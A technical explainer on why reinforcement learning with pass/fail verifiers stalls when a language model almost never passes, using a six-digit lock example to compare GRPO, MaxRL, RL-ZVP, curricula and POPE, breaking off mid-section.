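# How a learner gets started when a pass/fail checker almost never passes an attempt

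## Why does a pass/fail checker teach nothing until something passes?

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a separate procedure scores the attempt, and a training rule adjusts the program to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest case, the score comes from a checker, which marks a finished attempt as pass or fail. A checker can be a script that compares a final number with an answer key, or a set of tests for a piece of code. Much of the recent training of language models in mathematics and programming works this way and is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers call the checker a "verifier".

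Pass/fail checkers are appealing largely because they take little compute to run and are hard to game. But if the learner fails every attempt at a hard task, all the attempts get the same score, and a training rule that relies on differences between scores can't improve the learner.

### The terms, and a lock with six digits

A learner's policy assigns a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response, so the policy gives the probability of each response to that prompt (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An attempt, which papers call a "rollout" or "trajectory", is one complete try sampled from the policy. The pass rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt passes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, which equals 1 − (1 −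 p)^k if the attempts are independent.

A combination lock is a simple example. Its hidden six-digit code never changes, and there are a million possible codes. On each attempt, the learner enters six digits and the checker reports only whether the lock opened, so five correct digits produce the same "fail" as none. The learner's policy holds ten adjustable numbers for each of the six positions, and a softmax turns each set of ten into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. At the start, every digit has a probability of one tenth, so the pass rate is one in a million and random guessing takes a million attempts on average.

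### What the training rule computes

Let the reward r be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average reward is then just the pass rate, so to train the learner is to raise p. Writing π(y) for the probability of attempt y, and summing over all possible attempts,

p = Σ π(y) r(y).

Policy gradient methods raise p by climbing its slope. They estimate ∇p, the direction in which a small change to the policy's adjustable numbers raises p fastest, and take a step that way. The checker's verdict on a given attempt does not depend on the policy, so only π(y) changes along the slope. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

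∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)].

The rewriting turns the slope into an average over attempts that the policy itself produces, and sampling can estimate an average. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes attempt y more probable; call it the push towards y. To estimate the gradient, the training program samples G attempts, multiplies each push by that attempt's reward, and averages:

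estimate = (1/G) Σ rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ).

A failed attempt has a reward of 0, so only passing attempts contribute to the gradient estimate. If all G attempts fail, the estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change. The next G attempts are then drawn from the same probabilities, so the learner doesn't become more likely to succeed, however many attempts fail.

Almost all of the difficulty is in getting the first pass, because one pass makes the next much more likely. Suppose the learner on the lock enters the right code and takes a single step of size one along the push. The probability of each correct digit rises from 10% to about 23%, which raises the pass rate from one in a million to about one in 6,400.

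### Groups that fail together

Practical systems usually subtract a baseline from the reward and multiply the difference, called the advantage, by the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. The advantage measures how much better the attempt did than some reference level. Subtracting a constant baseline does not change the expected policy gradient. The probabilities of all attempts always sum to one, so the log-probability gradients average to zero under the policy, and so does any constant multiple of them.

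The baseline that matters most here comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, call the standard method for reasoning. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each one with its own group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

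where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both one half, so the passes get an advantage of about +1 and the failures about −1. If all four fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator is 0 − 0. The advantages are exactly zero, and no choice of learning rate can turn them into an update. A group in which every attempt passes has the same effect, though there it does less harm.

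Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the whole update in one expression. If k of the G attempts pass, the update equals

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average push of the passes − average push of the failures),

and it is zero when k is 0 or G. So failures do contribute under GRPO, unlike in the plain estimate, but only when at least one pass sits in the same group. A lone pass then gets a great deal of weight. By the formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), its advantage is the square root of the number of failures divided by the number of passes, which for one pass among 16 attempts comes to about 3.9. Each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26.

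How often does a group contain a pass? One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and G independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − p)^G,

which is pass@k with k equal to the group size. Take a pass rate of 0.001 and groups of 16. Then 0.999^16 is about 0.984, and the chance of a pass is about 1.6%, or one group in 63. For small p the answer is close to G times p, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for the chance that a group contains both outcomes. On the lock, a group of 16 contains a pass about once in 62,500 groups.

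All-fail groups are also common in training on problems much easier than these. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, with groups of four. Of 800 groups logged from one run, 54.75% were all-fail and another 14.5% were all-pass, so about 69% were unanimous. The model answered about a quarter of the problems correctly at the start, and if it had passed every problem at that rate, only 32% of groups would have been unanimous. The actual share was higher because pass rates differ between problems. A model that nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others produces far more unanimous groups than one with the same average pass rate on every problem.

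### Three different zeros

A gradient estimate of zero can have three causes, and the right response differs for each.

The pass rate p may be exactly zero, meaning that nothing the policy can produce would pass. Since p can't go below zero, its slope there is also zero, and more sampling is useless. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) states that most existing methods provably fail to learn from questions the model always fails. An exact zero probably comes from the set-up more often than from the policy, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. For example, the answer key may contain a mistake, or the parser may reject every answer format. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run that came close to this on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where a cap of 256 tokens cut off every attempt before it finished. With a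 cap of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of attempts ran over and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3, so neither the model's arithmetic nor the algorithm had been at fault.

When the pass rate is tiny but positive, the true gradient exists but is also tiny. From the formula above, ∇p equals p times the average push of the passing attempts, so at a pass rate of one in a million the gradient is about a millionth as long as a typical push. Even a perfect measurement of it would yield a very small step. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general bound for any reward within a fixed range. For a given prompt, the length of the expected gradient is at most the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3, times a factor that depends on the network and the length of the output. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation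 is √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks towards zero along with p. Their controlled experiments ruled out insufficient exploration as an explanation and still found extremely slow improvement. The models were small by current standards (GPT-2 and T5-base), but the theorem does not depend on model size. An optimizer such as Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and the prompt's share of that gradient stays negligible next to that of the other prompts.

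GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the effect somewhat. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a gradient that scales with √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.032 at a pass rate p of 0.001, or about 30 times p. But the derivation uses the true pass rate where GRPO uses the group's average, which treats the group as infinitely large. With 16 attempts per group at the same pass rate, Bay and Yearick's multiplier averages only about 0.004 across all possible groups, because most groups contain no passes and so contribute nothing.

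The remaining cause is bad luck. A learner that solves a problem one time in four will fail all four attempts in a group 32% of the time. The group then gives a gradient estimate of zero even though the true gradient is not zero, and a larger group or another try will usually fix this. On the Big-Math collection of about 215,000 problems, Bay and Yearick estimate from the recorded pass rates of an 8-billion-parameter model that 44% of groups of eight would either all pass or all fail, against 17% of groups of 64. Much of the missing signal in groups of eight was therefore due to chance.

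In practice, a tiny pass rate makes learning depend on luck. The average gradient on the lock is minute, but the learner gets no update for a very long time and then one large one, rather than a steady series of small ones.

A finite run of failures, even 128 of them, can only put an upper bound on p, but papers sometimes treat it as a pass rate of zero. Nie and colleagues report that 57.5% of their training problems initially had a pass rate of zero. Their other figures (22.5% of problems at a pass rate of one, an overall mean of 0.325, and a 90% chance that two attempts agree) are consistent only if the remaining problems had a pass rate of about one half. Two attempts per problem would produce this pattern, so "zero" most likely means that both attempts failed. Bay and Yearick similarly treat the 4% of Big-Math problems with no pass in 64 attempts as giving no signal at any group size,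 which is true only if their real pass rate is zero.

### A run that stayed at zero for 156 steps

In Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning, the task was far beyond the base model's ability and the checker required an exact match. The reward was 0.000 at the first training step and still 0.000 after 156 steps. Every attempt in every group failed, so every advantage was zero and training did not improve the model. Verma blames the choice of task and the lack of an easier version to start from, and now recommends a probe before launch, stopping to change the task if early attempts produce no passes and no mixed groups.

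This is one practitioner's account of one run, with no measurement of the underlying pass rate, so we can't tell whether p was zero or just very small, though the difference had no effect during those 156 steps.

A run can log zeros on most steps and still be learning, though. Verma also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem, and about 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The run looked so broken that Verma drafted the order to stop it. But on the mixed steps, where some attempts passed and others failed, the mean reward was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily. Loss can also keep changing when the part that depends on reward provides no learning signal, because it can include a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Verma recommends logging the share of groups in which every attempt fails and, separately,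 the share in which every attempt passes.

### Why not punish failure?

In GRPO, scoring failures −1 instead of 0 to push the policy away from failed attempts changes nothing. If every attempt in a group scores −1, the group's mean is also −1, so the advantages are still zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* defines its rewards as +1 and −1, and the same arithmetic applies.

Changing the reward from r to 2r − 1 has an effect only if the training rule also drops the group average and uses the raw reward. The new reward equals 2(r − ½), so it subtracts a constant baseline of one half and doubles the result. The expected gradient becomes 2∇p, which points the same way as before, and halving the learning rate would cancel the difference in length. The updates also become noisier. On the lock, the average squared length of a one-attempt update rises by a factor of a million, because every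 failure now produces a full-sized update where it used to produce none.

Those pushes contain very little information about the correct code. Of the 999,999 wrong codes, 99,999 begin with the correct first digit, and 100,000 begin with any given wrong digit. A learner that punishes failures will therefore punish the correct first digit less than each of the others, but on average only by one part in 100,000. About 47% of random guesses have at least one correct digit in place, and a −1 makes those digits less likely along with the wrong ones. If the pass rate is exactly zero, even this small average signal vanishes, and the updates are a random walk.

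The claim that all-fail groups add only noise is too strong for training runs in general. Nie and colleagues tested the −1 rule with groups of four, and their model reached 73.8% on GSM8K, against 28.4% for the group-centred version and 25.5% before training, averaged over seven seeds. They also prove that under this rule all-fail groups contribute (1 − p)^(G−1) times ∇p to the expected gradient. But that contribution shrinks to zero as ∇p does. Their weakest model, which started at 17.4%, did not improve in 200 steps. In a transfer test on a harder set, MATH-500, with groups of eight, the −1 rule scored slightly lower (29.3% against 32.3%, over three seeds).

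Another detail in the paper may explain why the gain was so large where it appeared. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main evaluation, but passed 81.4% of sampled attempts in a separate test on 200 questions with a limit of 512 tokens. Training cut attempts off at 256 tokens. Plausibly, many training attempts failed because of length or answer format, and almost any change away from those failures made a correct answer easy to reach. By contrast, ruling out one wrong code on the lock leaves 999,998 other wrong codes and one right one.

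### Selection stalls too

Evolutionary search does not use gradients, but it also stalls on the lock. It keeps a population of candidates, copies the better-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeats. If all hundred codes in a population fail, they have the same score, so the method chooses parents at random and the population drifts. One of the hundred might have five correct digits, and changing one digit at random would then open the lock one time in 54. But that code has the same score as the other 99, so it is as likely as any of them to disappear in the next generation.

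A failed attempt on the lock shows only that one particular code is wrong. A learner that remembered every failed code could avoid repeating any, which would cut the average search from a million attempts to about half a million. If the code is random, no training rule can shorten the search further using the checker's verdicts alone, because the remaining codes are all equally likely. Opening the lock in a thousand attempts requires information from another source, and the four families of remedy (curricula, hindsight relabeling, archives of partial attempts and partial credit) differ in where that information comes from.

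## How rare is too rare, and can more sampling or a different objective find the first pass?

A run of 128 failures gives only an upper bound on the pass rate. If the pass rate is p, all 128 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^128, which is 28% at p = 1%, 8% at 2%, and 5% at 2.3%. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore 2.3%, because a model with a higher pass rate would have had more than a 95% chance of passing at least once. For n failures in a row, the bound is roughly 3/n.

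The bound doesn't determine which of the lower values is the true pass rate, p. Estimating p requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible pass rates before seeing any attempts. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after 128 failures p follows a Beta(1, 129) distribution, with density 129(1 − p)^128. Its mean is 1/130, or 0.77%, and its median is 0.54%. Under this distribution, another 128 attempts would contain at least one pass with probability 128/257, just under one half.

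I would not rely on that last figure, because it depends heavily on the uniform prior, which makes a pass rate between 50% and 60% as likely as one below 10%. That is an odd assumption for a problem chosen for its difficulty. If pass rates are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 100%, the chance of a pass in the next 128 attempts after the same 128 failures is only about 8%. On the lock, where we know the starting pass rate, the chance is about one in 7,800.

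### Many "unsolvable" problems are just rare

Researchers often build a hard training set by keeping only the problems that a model fails on every attempt. SOAR, a method that generates easier practice problems, starts from problems with no passes in 128 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts on average still has a 53% chance of failing all 128 and getting into the set.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) shows that models can solve many problems they first failed if given a modest number of extra attempts. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they had started from before reinforcement learning, giving each model eight attempts per problem. For four of the starting models, Yang found 121 cases in which a trained model solved a physics problem that its starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times. Given 56 more attempts at each problem,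 the starting models solved 87 of the 121. The share would probably be lower for a random sample of all-fail problems, because a trained version of the model had already solved each of these.

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on physics problems, using groups of 16 attempts. The hard set was 160 training problems that the model never solved during the first thirty updates. Before training, the model solved 24% of them within 64 attempts, and the share was still rising. Successive doublings of the number of attempts multiplied that share by 1.67, 1.53 and 1.39.

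Token limits like the one that cut off every attempt in Verma's Countdown run also inflate the count of unsolvable problems. When Yang raised the limit from about 12,000 tokens to about 16,000, the share of the hard set that the untrained model solved within 64 attempts rose from 24% to 44%, and the share of attempts that finished rose from 34% to 53%. Still, 34% of the set stayed unsolved at 64 attempts under every condition Yang tried, including those that gave the model help with the physics.

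### What sampling can afford

A learner with pass rate p needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one pass. That is 300 attempts at a pass rate of 1%, 30,000 at one in 10,000, and three million at the lock's one in a million.

Whether a pass rate is too low therefore depends on how many attempts the training run makes at each problem. Yang's main run visited each problem about twice, so a typical problem got 32 attempts. A problem with a 2.1% pass rate has an even chance of being passed at least once in 32 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is about 3%, so the model will learn nothing directly from most such problems during the whole run.

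Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that generating attempts took about half of each training step, so ten times as many attempts would make each step at least five times as long. The extra time may be worthwhile for a problem with a 1% pass rate, but even that many attempts would almost certainly fail to open the lock.

### Changing the objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate. We could instead maximize some increasing function of it, f(p), chosen to give rare successes more weight. By the chain rule,

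∇f(p) = f′(p) ∇p.

So for a single problem, every such objective keeps the direction of the step and changes only its length. The factor f′(p) is the problem's weight. The table gives this weight for four objectives, along with the average weight that a group of 16 attempts actually produces at a pass rate of 0.001.

| Objective f(p) | Weight f′(p) | Weight at p = 0.001 | Average weight from 16 attempts |
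|---|---|---|---|
| p (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO with an infinite group) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 31.6 | 3.9 |
| pass@16 | 16(1 − p)^15 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| log p (maximum likelihood) | 1/p | 1,000 | 15.9 |

GRPO belongs in this family because it divides by the standard deviation. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the pass rate p. With an infinitely large group, that function is 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is one over the standard deviation.

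The most ambitious of these objectives is log p. Its gradient is ∇p/p, which *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as giving more weight to inputs on which success is rare. This equals the gradient of an attempt's log-probability, averaged over passing attempts, with no factor of p, so in theory the true gradient no longer shrinks with p.

The trouble comes in estimating it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an expansion of the logarithm to write the gradient as a sum over pass@k:

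∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Stopping the sum after one term gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and keeping every term gives maximum likelihood. But the later terms concern events such as at least one pass in a thousand attempts, and estimating their gradients takes more samples, especially when p is small, so the method, MaxRL, keeps only a finite number of terms. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the estimator for N attempts, which averages the pushes of the attempts that passed, or returns zero if none did. Its expected value exactly equals the sum cut off after N terms.

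We can work out what weight this delivers. The estimator is nonzero only when the group contains a pass, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and in that case its expected value is ∇p/p. The average weight is therefore

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p,

which is close to N when p is small. With 16 attempts on the lock, the weight is 16, a long way from the million that log p promises. The missing factor is the rarity of the first pass.

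In the lock example, the second pass comes far sooner with MaxRL, but the first does not. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 opens the lock and the learner takes a step of size one. The ordinary estimate divides the update from that attempt by 16, which raises the pass rate from one in a million to about one in 714,000. MaxRL uses the full update, which raises it to one in 6,400, the figure given earlier. The first pass still takes 62,500 groups on average under either rule, because neither changes the policy before then.

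A larger learning rate would have the same effect on a single lock. The choice of objective matters more when many problems share one model. An update that raises one problem's pass rate from 50% to 51% and halves another's from 0.1% to 0.05% increases the sum of the pass rates but lowers the sum of their logarithms. Training on pass@16 neglects partly solved problems even more than training on the logarithm does. When a problem's pass rate is one half, its pass@16 is 99.998% and its weight is 0.0005, so training does almost nothing to make the model more reliable on it. That is fine for a user who can check 16 answers and keep a good one, but not for someone who wants a single answer.

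The same limit appears in an idealized version of GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) assumes that each round finds the exact best policy, subject to a penalty for drifting from the original model. The odds of passing after a round then equal the original model's odds multiplied by an exponential factor. This factor can be very large when success is rare, but if the original odds are zero, they stay zero. If the odds are merely tiny, a real run still has to sample a pass before it can apply the factor. In experiments for POPE, a method that starts attempts partway along a known solution, neither pass@k training nor an entropy bonus solved the hard problems.

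### Getting an update out of failures

Le and colleagues take another approach and extract an update from the all-fail groups themselves. Their method, RL-ZVP, is ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both passes and failures. When every attempt fails, it gives the token at position t the advantage

Aₜ = −α (H_max − Hₜ).

Here Hₜ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that position, H_max is the highest entropy anywhere in the same attempt, and α is a constant. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain of its next token and high when many tokens are plausible. So the tokens the model chose with confidence get the largest penalties, and the token where it was most uncertain gets none. The aim is to discourage the failed attempt while sparing the points where the reasoning could have gone another way.

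RL-ZVP treats the entropy as a fixed multiplier and never differentiates it, so unlike an entropy bonus, it does not push the policy directly towards less certain choices.

In all-fail groups, then, RL-ZVP penalizes a token less when the model was more uncertain at that position. But the entropy at a position is the same whichever token the model picks there, so it can't separate a good choice from a bad one. On the lock, all ten digits start out equally likely in all six positions. Every entropy equals the maximum, every penalty is zero, and RL-ZVP stalls exactly as GRPO does. If the policy already put 90% on the correct first digit, the penalty would fall on that position alone and would mostly hit the correct digit. Averaged over many attempts, the effects of these penalties would nearly cancel, for the same reason that a constant baseline has no effect.

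In a language model the cancellation is incomplete, because an early token influences everything after it. Some tokens lead to a higher peak of entropy later, which increases the penalties. Others lead to longer attempts, which reduces the penalties because Le and colleagues' loss divides each attempt's total by its length. On a problem that never passes, the average effect should therefore be to favour long failures without a sharp peak in entropy. In their experiments, entropy did fall and responses did get longer. Le and colleagues attribute both changes to better reasoning, and because accuracy also rose, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

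Across six mathematics test sets, RL-ZVP was more accurate than GRPO by an average of 5.15 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.84 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch at the start, so all-fail groups dominated its early training. Over the larger model's first 200 gradient steps, accuracy dropped sharply with GRPO but climbed steadily with RL-ZVP.

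It is less clear how much of this comes from the failures, because the method also rewards groups in which every attempt passes. Le and colleagues removed one part at a time with the smaller model and averaged accuracy over three test sets. Accuracy was 46.79 with GRPO, 47.25 with only the all-fail penalties, 47.75 with only the all-pass rewards, and 49.90 with the full method. Replacing the entropy weights with a flat +1 or −1 gave 46.88, hardly better than GRPO. The results are also sensitive to α. A value of 0.10 worked best, 0.05 erased the gain, and 0.30 left the model below GRPO.

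All of these are test scores, which don't measure how many training problems went from no passes to a first one. The lock suggests that this number could be small where nothing else in training helps. Novelty bonuses, which reward the learner for reaching new states, at least give it a reason to try something different, and they are better suited to methods that store partial attempts.

### What happens after a pass

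Yang's experiment partly supports the idea that learning is easy after the first pass. When the model had solved a problem in one to six of eight attempts, its solve rate on the next visit was 0.16 to 0.18 higher. At the two extremes, the gains were only 0.05 and 0.02. Yang describes the pattern as p(1 − p), the variance of a 0/1 reward, but the fit is loose. The formula's value more than doubles from one pass in eight to four, while the measured gains in that range were almost flat.

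Yang then trained repeatedly on 60 hard problems, all of which the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts. With 64 attempts at a problem each time it came up, the solve rate on those problems rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in a later test. Mixing the model's own earlier successes into the groups of attempts raised it further to 0.31, but this only works once the model has solved a problem. The model didn't improve on the other 293 hard problems or on a separate held-out set.

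To look for subtler transfer, Yang paired each of the 160 problems in the hard set with a much easier twin that needed the same physics and method. In the main run, the model improved by 0.096 more on twins of problems on which it had earned reward than on the other twins (95% interval 0.008 to 0.182). The interval included zero after adjusting for either the starting model's scores or the kind of problem. There was no detectable difference on twins that the model could finish both before and after training. So the experiment neither shows nor rules out a transfer of physics knowledge. It covers one model and one subject, mostly with a single run per condition.

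The habit of finishing on time did spread. On the held-out problems, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.26 in the main run. The share of attempts that finished went from 39% to 69%, while accuracy among finished attempts stayed at 38%. This can help with the first pass, because a model that learns to finish on problems it already solves can then complete an attempt at one it has never solved. The lock has no shared habit of this kind to learn. Finishing more often probably explains part of the rise on the 160 hard problems, where the share solved within eight attempts went from 5.6% to 34.4%.

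Models still rarely solve some other problems even after a first correct attempt. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics and tracked the hard problems, those with an initial pass rate below 10%. They call a problem unlearnable if it produced at least one correct attempt during training but still had a pass rate below 10% at the end, measured with 32 attempts. To reduce noise, they ran each training three times and counted only problems that met the definition in all three runs. Between 17% and 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable, while the models learned 14% to 32%. The cutoff is a little harsh, since a problem whose pass rate rose from 0.5% to 8% would count as unlearnable despite a sixteenfold improvement.

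A shortage of correct attempts does not seem to explain the gap between these problems and the learnable ones. Chen and colleagues fixed every group at one correct and seven incorrect attempts, reusing stored successes where necessary. The learnable problems then improved more slowly, but the gap remained. It also remained when they used groups of 64 attempts on the unlearnable problems alone, trained the model on correct solutions with supervision, loosened the limits on the size of updates, or removed the penalty for drifting from the original model.

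Their best clue came from comparing gradients. They sampled 1,000 attempts at each of 100 problems of each kind, kept the correct ones, and measured how similar the resulting gradients were across problems. Easy problems had very similar gradients. The gradients of the unlearnable problems resembled neither the rest nor one another, so progress on other problems did little to help with them. Many of the correct answers to unlearnable problems also followed incoherent or mistaken reasoning, and making that reasoning more likely does not necessarily make the answer more reliable.

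This seems to conflict with Yang's result, in which the average solve rate on 60 problems nearly tripled. But Yang's model was larger, it already solved the problems in one attempt in ten on average, and the average could rise even if some problems never improved. Chen and colleagues found that neither extra variants of the problems nor a curriculum did much to fix the gradients during reinforcement learning. Extensive mid-training, a further round of training before reinforcement learning begins, did bring the gradients of hard problems closer to those of the other problems.

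## Can training start partway along a known solution?

A backward curriculum starts the learner one step from success, trains it until it can take that step, and then moves the starting point further back. The checker stays the same, and the extra information comes from a known solution.

Suppose a trainer who knows the lock's six-digit code fills in the first five digits and leaves the last to the learner. One attempt in ten now passes, so the first pass takes ten attempts on average. The trainer then fills in only four digits. The learner has to find the fifth and enter the sixth, which it already knows, and that takes about ten more attempts. Six rounds take about 60 attempts instead of a million, because the attempts needed for each digit add up rather than multiply.

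The figure of 60 holds only if one pass teaches a digit for good. With steps of size one, as before, a digit needs eleven passes to reach a probability of 90%. If the start moves back whenever the newest digit reaches 90%, the whole process takes about 180 attempts, and the learner can then open the bare lock nearly 80% of the time.

A trainer who knows the code could train the policy to copy it, but copying works less well on more complex tasks. A recording of one game doesn't show a player how to recover from a mistake, and training a model to imitate human proofs can make it worse at mathematics, as some of the results below show.

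### Robot arms and Montezuma's Revenge

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to simulated robots that had to insert a key or put a ring on a peg. The method needed only one example of the finished state, not a worked solution. Short runs of random actions from that state produced nearby starting positions, and training concentrated on those from which the robot succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. As the robot improved, the starting positions spread further from the finished state.

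Salimans and Chen (*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, 2018) trained an agent using a recording of one human game. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player has to make many exact moves in a row before scoring. Training began near the end of the recording, and the starting point moved earlier whenever the agent matched or beat the human's score from that point on in at least a fifth of its attempts. The agent eventually scored 74,500 points, the best published result at the time.

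Both methods need a simulator that can resume from a chosen state. This is easy with a language model because the state is just text, so a partial solution can go in the prompt. Methods that return to states the learner found itself form a separate family.

### Problems with no pass in 128 attempts

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tried guided starts on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. They kept a problem only if the model failed all 128 attempts at it. Each attempt could run to 32,000 tokens, so probably few of the failures were answers cut off by the limit. In a later evaluation, the untrained model passed 0.57% of its attempts on this hard set, or about one in 175. The filter therefore let in many problems that the model could solve, but only rarely, as expected from the bound in the previous section.

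The first experiments did not use a known solution. When trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being less certain of its next token, the model could solve about the same share of problems as after ordinary training. Entropy rose sharply early in the run, and the model never recovered.

Raising GRPO's clipping limit did no better. The limit restricts how much an update can increase a token's probability, so a higher one should let the model learn more from a rare pass. But Qu and colleagues argue that one step towards an unlikely solution takes probability away from tokens that were previously likely, without fitting the new solution properly. The model becomes less certain, its later attempts become more random, and the effect grows with further updates.

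Training on pass@k gave worse results as k rose, measured by both pass@1 and pass@k. As we saw earlier, this objective can't produce a first pass. Qu and colleagues add that it shrinks the difference in reward between correct and incorrect attempts, which slows learning when correct attempts are rare.

### When easy problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues also tested whether skills from easier problems would carry over, by mixing the 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, then levelled off below the result of training on the hard set alone. When the added problems had a 60% solve rate, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones.

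They attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. A learner that trains on its own attempts improves fastest on the problems where it already earns reward. Because all the problems share one set of parameters, those improvements can hold back progress on the others.

For example, suppose a second lock opens whenever the first digit is 3, and the learner can't tell which lock it is facing. The learner soon enters 3 first 90% of the time. If the hard lock's code begins with 7, the chance of a correct first digit falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and the pass rate falls from one in a million to one in nine million. If the hard lock's code also begins with 3, the same training raises the pass rate ninefold.

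Mixing in easy problems also leaves a smaller share of each batch for the hard ones, which would slow progress even without interference. A smaller experiment by Qu and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They trained on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy companion. They compared numerical representations of the problem texts to choose companions that were either very similar to the hard problem or very different from it. Both kinds of companion had about the same initial pass rate.

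When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it often got no reward until it succeeded by chance, and then it learned the problem quickly. Adding the unrelated companion problem made learning much slower. Learning was faster with the related companion than with the unrelated one, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it was faster than training on the hard problem alone. The main text describes a slight speed-up, while a figure caption describes a slowdown. Both companions took up the same amount of space in the batch, so dilution can't explain the difference between them. The model learned fastest when the hard problem was paired with a guided version of itself.

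This illustration uses a handful of problems, so it doesn't show that easier problems are generally harmful. In other experiments, training on some mixtures of problems did help learners solve ones they previously couldn't.

### A short prefix and an even mix

In POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), the prompt includes the beginning of a human-written solution and an instruction to build on it. To choose the prefix, Qu and colleagues tried several evenly spaced cut-off points and took the shortest prefix from which the untrained model produced a correct answer. If no prefix worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The training set contained each hard problem twice, once with its prefix and once without.

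Unlike a backward curriculum, POPE never moves the start, and on the lock this would take many more attempts. With five digits filled in, the learner needs ten attempts to find the last one, but then about 100,000 to find the other five when nothing is filled in. With three filled in, each half takes about 1,000 attempts, which is the best a single fixed prefix can do. This may explain why a short prefix is preferable to a long one that makes the guided problem easy.

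The table gives the main results in percentages. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and every test uses the bare problems.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
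| Hard + 256 easy, POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy, POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |

Ordinary training on the hard set raised pass@16 from 7% to 33%. POPE added another ten points to pass@16, but only about two to pass@1. Guidance made much more difference when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems, with pass@1 on the hard set reaching 14.0% with guidance and 2.2% without it. This result is probably more useful, since practical training sets usually contain many easy problems. On AIME, though, the runs with and without guidance scored about the same.

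Fine-tuning the model to imitate full human solutions left it scoring well below its untrained level on both competitions. Qu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it on the prefix followed by its own successful continuation. This reached 5.1% pass@1 on the hard set, less than half the score from ordinary reinforcement learning. They think human solutions are too unlike the model's own reasoning to be good training targets, even when they are good hints.

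Partial solutions probably won't be enough for every problem. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge may be unable to use them, and would then need direct training on that knowledge.

### Why help with half a solution carries over

A model that learns to finish a solution from a given prefix doesn't automatically learn to produce the prefix. On the lock, finding the last three digits gives no information about the first three. Yet in Qu and colleagues' experiments, training with a fixed prefix also improved performance on problems given without one.

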